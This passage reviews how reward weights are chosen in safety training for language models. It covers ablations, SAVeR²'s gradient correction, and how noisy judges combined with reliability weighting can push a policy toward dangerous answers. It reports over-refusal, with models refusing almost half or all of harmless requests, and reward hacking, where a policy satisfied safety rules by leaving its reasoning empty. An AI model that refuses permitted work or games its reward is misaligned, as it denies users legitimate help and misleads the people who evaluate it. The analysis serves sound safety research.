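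The mix of training tasks acts as another set of weights. RUBAS trained on 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 harmless ones. Helpfulness has two thirds of the weight on harmless tasks, but if all four scores applied to every task, it would have about 6% of the weight over the whole dataset.

Removing one score at a time shows what each contributes. Safety here is 100 minus the average risk on four benchmarks.

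| Reward | Safety | Ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without the final response score | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Without the tool choice score | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
| Without the tool inputs score | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Without the helpfulness score | slightly higher | 77.4 |

The tool inputs score is meant to measure safety, but removing it made the model safer and less useful. A developer who raised its weight to improve safety might therefore make the model less safe. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, since the team describes repeating runs only when a model had broken down.

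One of those breakdowns shows why safety scores need to be read with a second measure. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had an average risk of 11.8%, less than half of RUBAS's 24.8%. But it completed only 0.2% of ordinary tool tasks, because it produced repetitive text or failed to call any tool.

RUBAS also had to subtract 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning was empty, because the policy could otherwise satisfy the safety rules by leaving out its reasoning.

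*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested weights for models that reason before they answer. For harmful prompts, the reward adds four scores: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the output avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The researchers kept the first weight at 1 and varied the other three. Equal weights gave the best results. Training became unstable when either agreement or usefulness was given four times the weight.

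This gives equal weights limited support. The team judged the results on two safety benchmarks, so a setting that made the model refuse too much could still have come first. A weight of 4 is also a large step, and a weight nearer 1.5 might have done well.

Leaving out the harmlessness score lowered the share of jailbreaks the model resisted in one benchmark from 98.4% with the full method to 66.4%.

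SAVeR² balances safety against reasoning ability differently. At each training step, it calculates one update that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. For example, if the safety update is (1, −1) and the reasoning update is (0, 1), the safety update becomes (1, 0). This correction uses no weight, but it still prioritizes reasoning, because only the safety update changes when the two conflict. A developer who wanted to prioritize safety would correct the reasoning update instead.

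### Over-refusal

A model can get a high safety score by refusing too many requests. Sun and colleagues measured this over-refusal on three sets of harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Refuses harmless prompts | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0 |
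| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.0 |

The version trained without harmless prompts scored highest on safety, but it refused almost half of the requests it should have answered. Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for recognising them and answering well, halved these refusals and lowered the safety score by three points. The model still refused nearly five times as often as before training.

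The first version's rewards applied only to harmful prompts, so no weighting of them could have directly taught the model to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. In OpenAI's work on Rule Based Rewards, a model trained on human labels similarly refused every safe request until the team added examples of bad refusals. Developers who see over-refusal should therefore check the training prompts before they adjust the weights.

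### Reliability weights on responses and prompts

*RAR²* and RaRE improved policies by filtering out unreliable judgments, but their scores on professional questions don't measure how often the policies would refuse harmless requests. Two other methods apply reliability weights during training, but not to the rules.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) weights each response. It multiplies the response's advantage by

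signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance is larger if the reward model is less certain about that response. If the signal variance is 1, a noise variance of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8, and a noise variance of 4 gives 0.2. An odd response with a mistakenly high reward then has little influence on training, which makes exploitation harder. But the weight shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If a response is harmful in an unusual way and the reward model is unsure about it, training will hardly discourage it.

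*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) weights whole prompts, giving less weight to those where the policy's responses differ widely in meaning. This makes training steadier but, as the paper acknowledges, also changes the objective. Responses are likely to differ widely when a policy sometimes complies with a borderline request and sometimes refuses, so the method may underweight the prompts from which the policy could learn most about safety. A second factor raises the weight of prompts with informative rewards, which could offset this.

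Researchers could test reliability weights on rules directly by training policies on the same set of safety rules with four different weightings: equal weights, importance weights, reliability weights, and the same reliability weights shuffled among the rules. They would then count each policy's severe violations, minor violations and refusals of harmless requests.

### Severe harms with noisy ratings

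Reliability weighting is most dangerous when it weakens a rule against a severe harm because judges find that harm hard to recognise. Suppose a policy is initially equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt. One gives dangerous instructions and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 on the harm rule. The other declines, offers alternatives, and scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 on the harm rule. The two weights add up to 1, and λ is 0.1.

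The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the dangerous answer. In the last column, the judge makes a fresh random mistake on the harm rule 30% of the time.

| Weight on the harm rule | Accurate judge | Judge wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 83% |

With the noisy judge, the safe answer passes the harm rule 70% of the time and the dangerous one passes 30% of the time. Their average scores differ by 0.4 instead of 1, so the noise has already weakened the rule. A reliability method that then cuts the rule's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 weakens the rule further, and the model usually gives the dangerous answer. To bring the rate of dangerous answers back to 5%, the developer would have to raise the weight to 0.875.

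Raising the weight is safe only if the mistakes are random. If the judge consistently flags harmless chemistry questions, a higher weight trains the policy to refuse them.

Repeating the judgment can help with random mistakes, depending on how the developer combines the verdicts. Averaging five verdicts makes training less noisy but leaves the gap between the two answers at 0.4. Taking the majority verdict instead raises the gap to 0.67. With a weight of 0.5, this lowers the dangerous answer's share from 50% to 20%.
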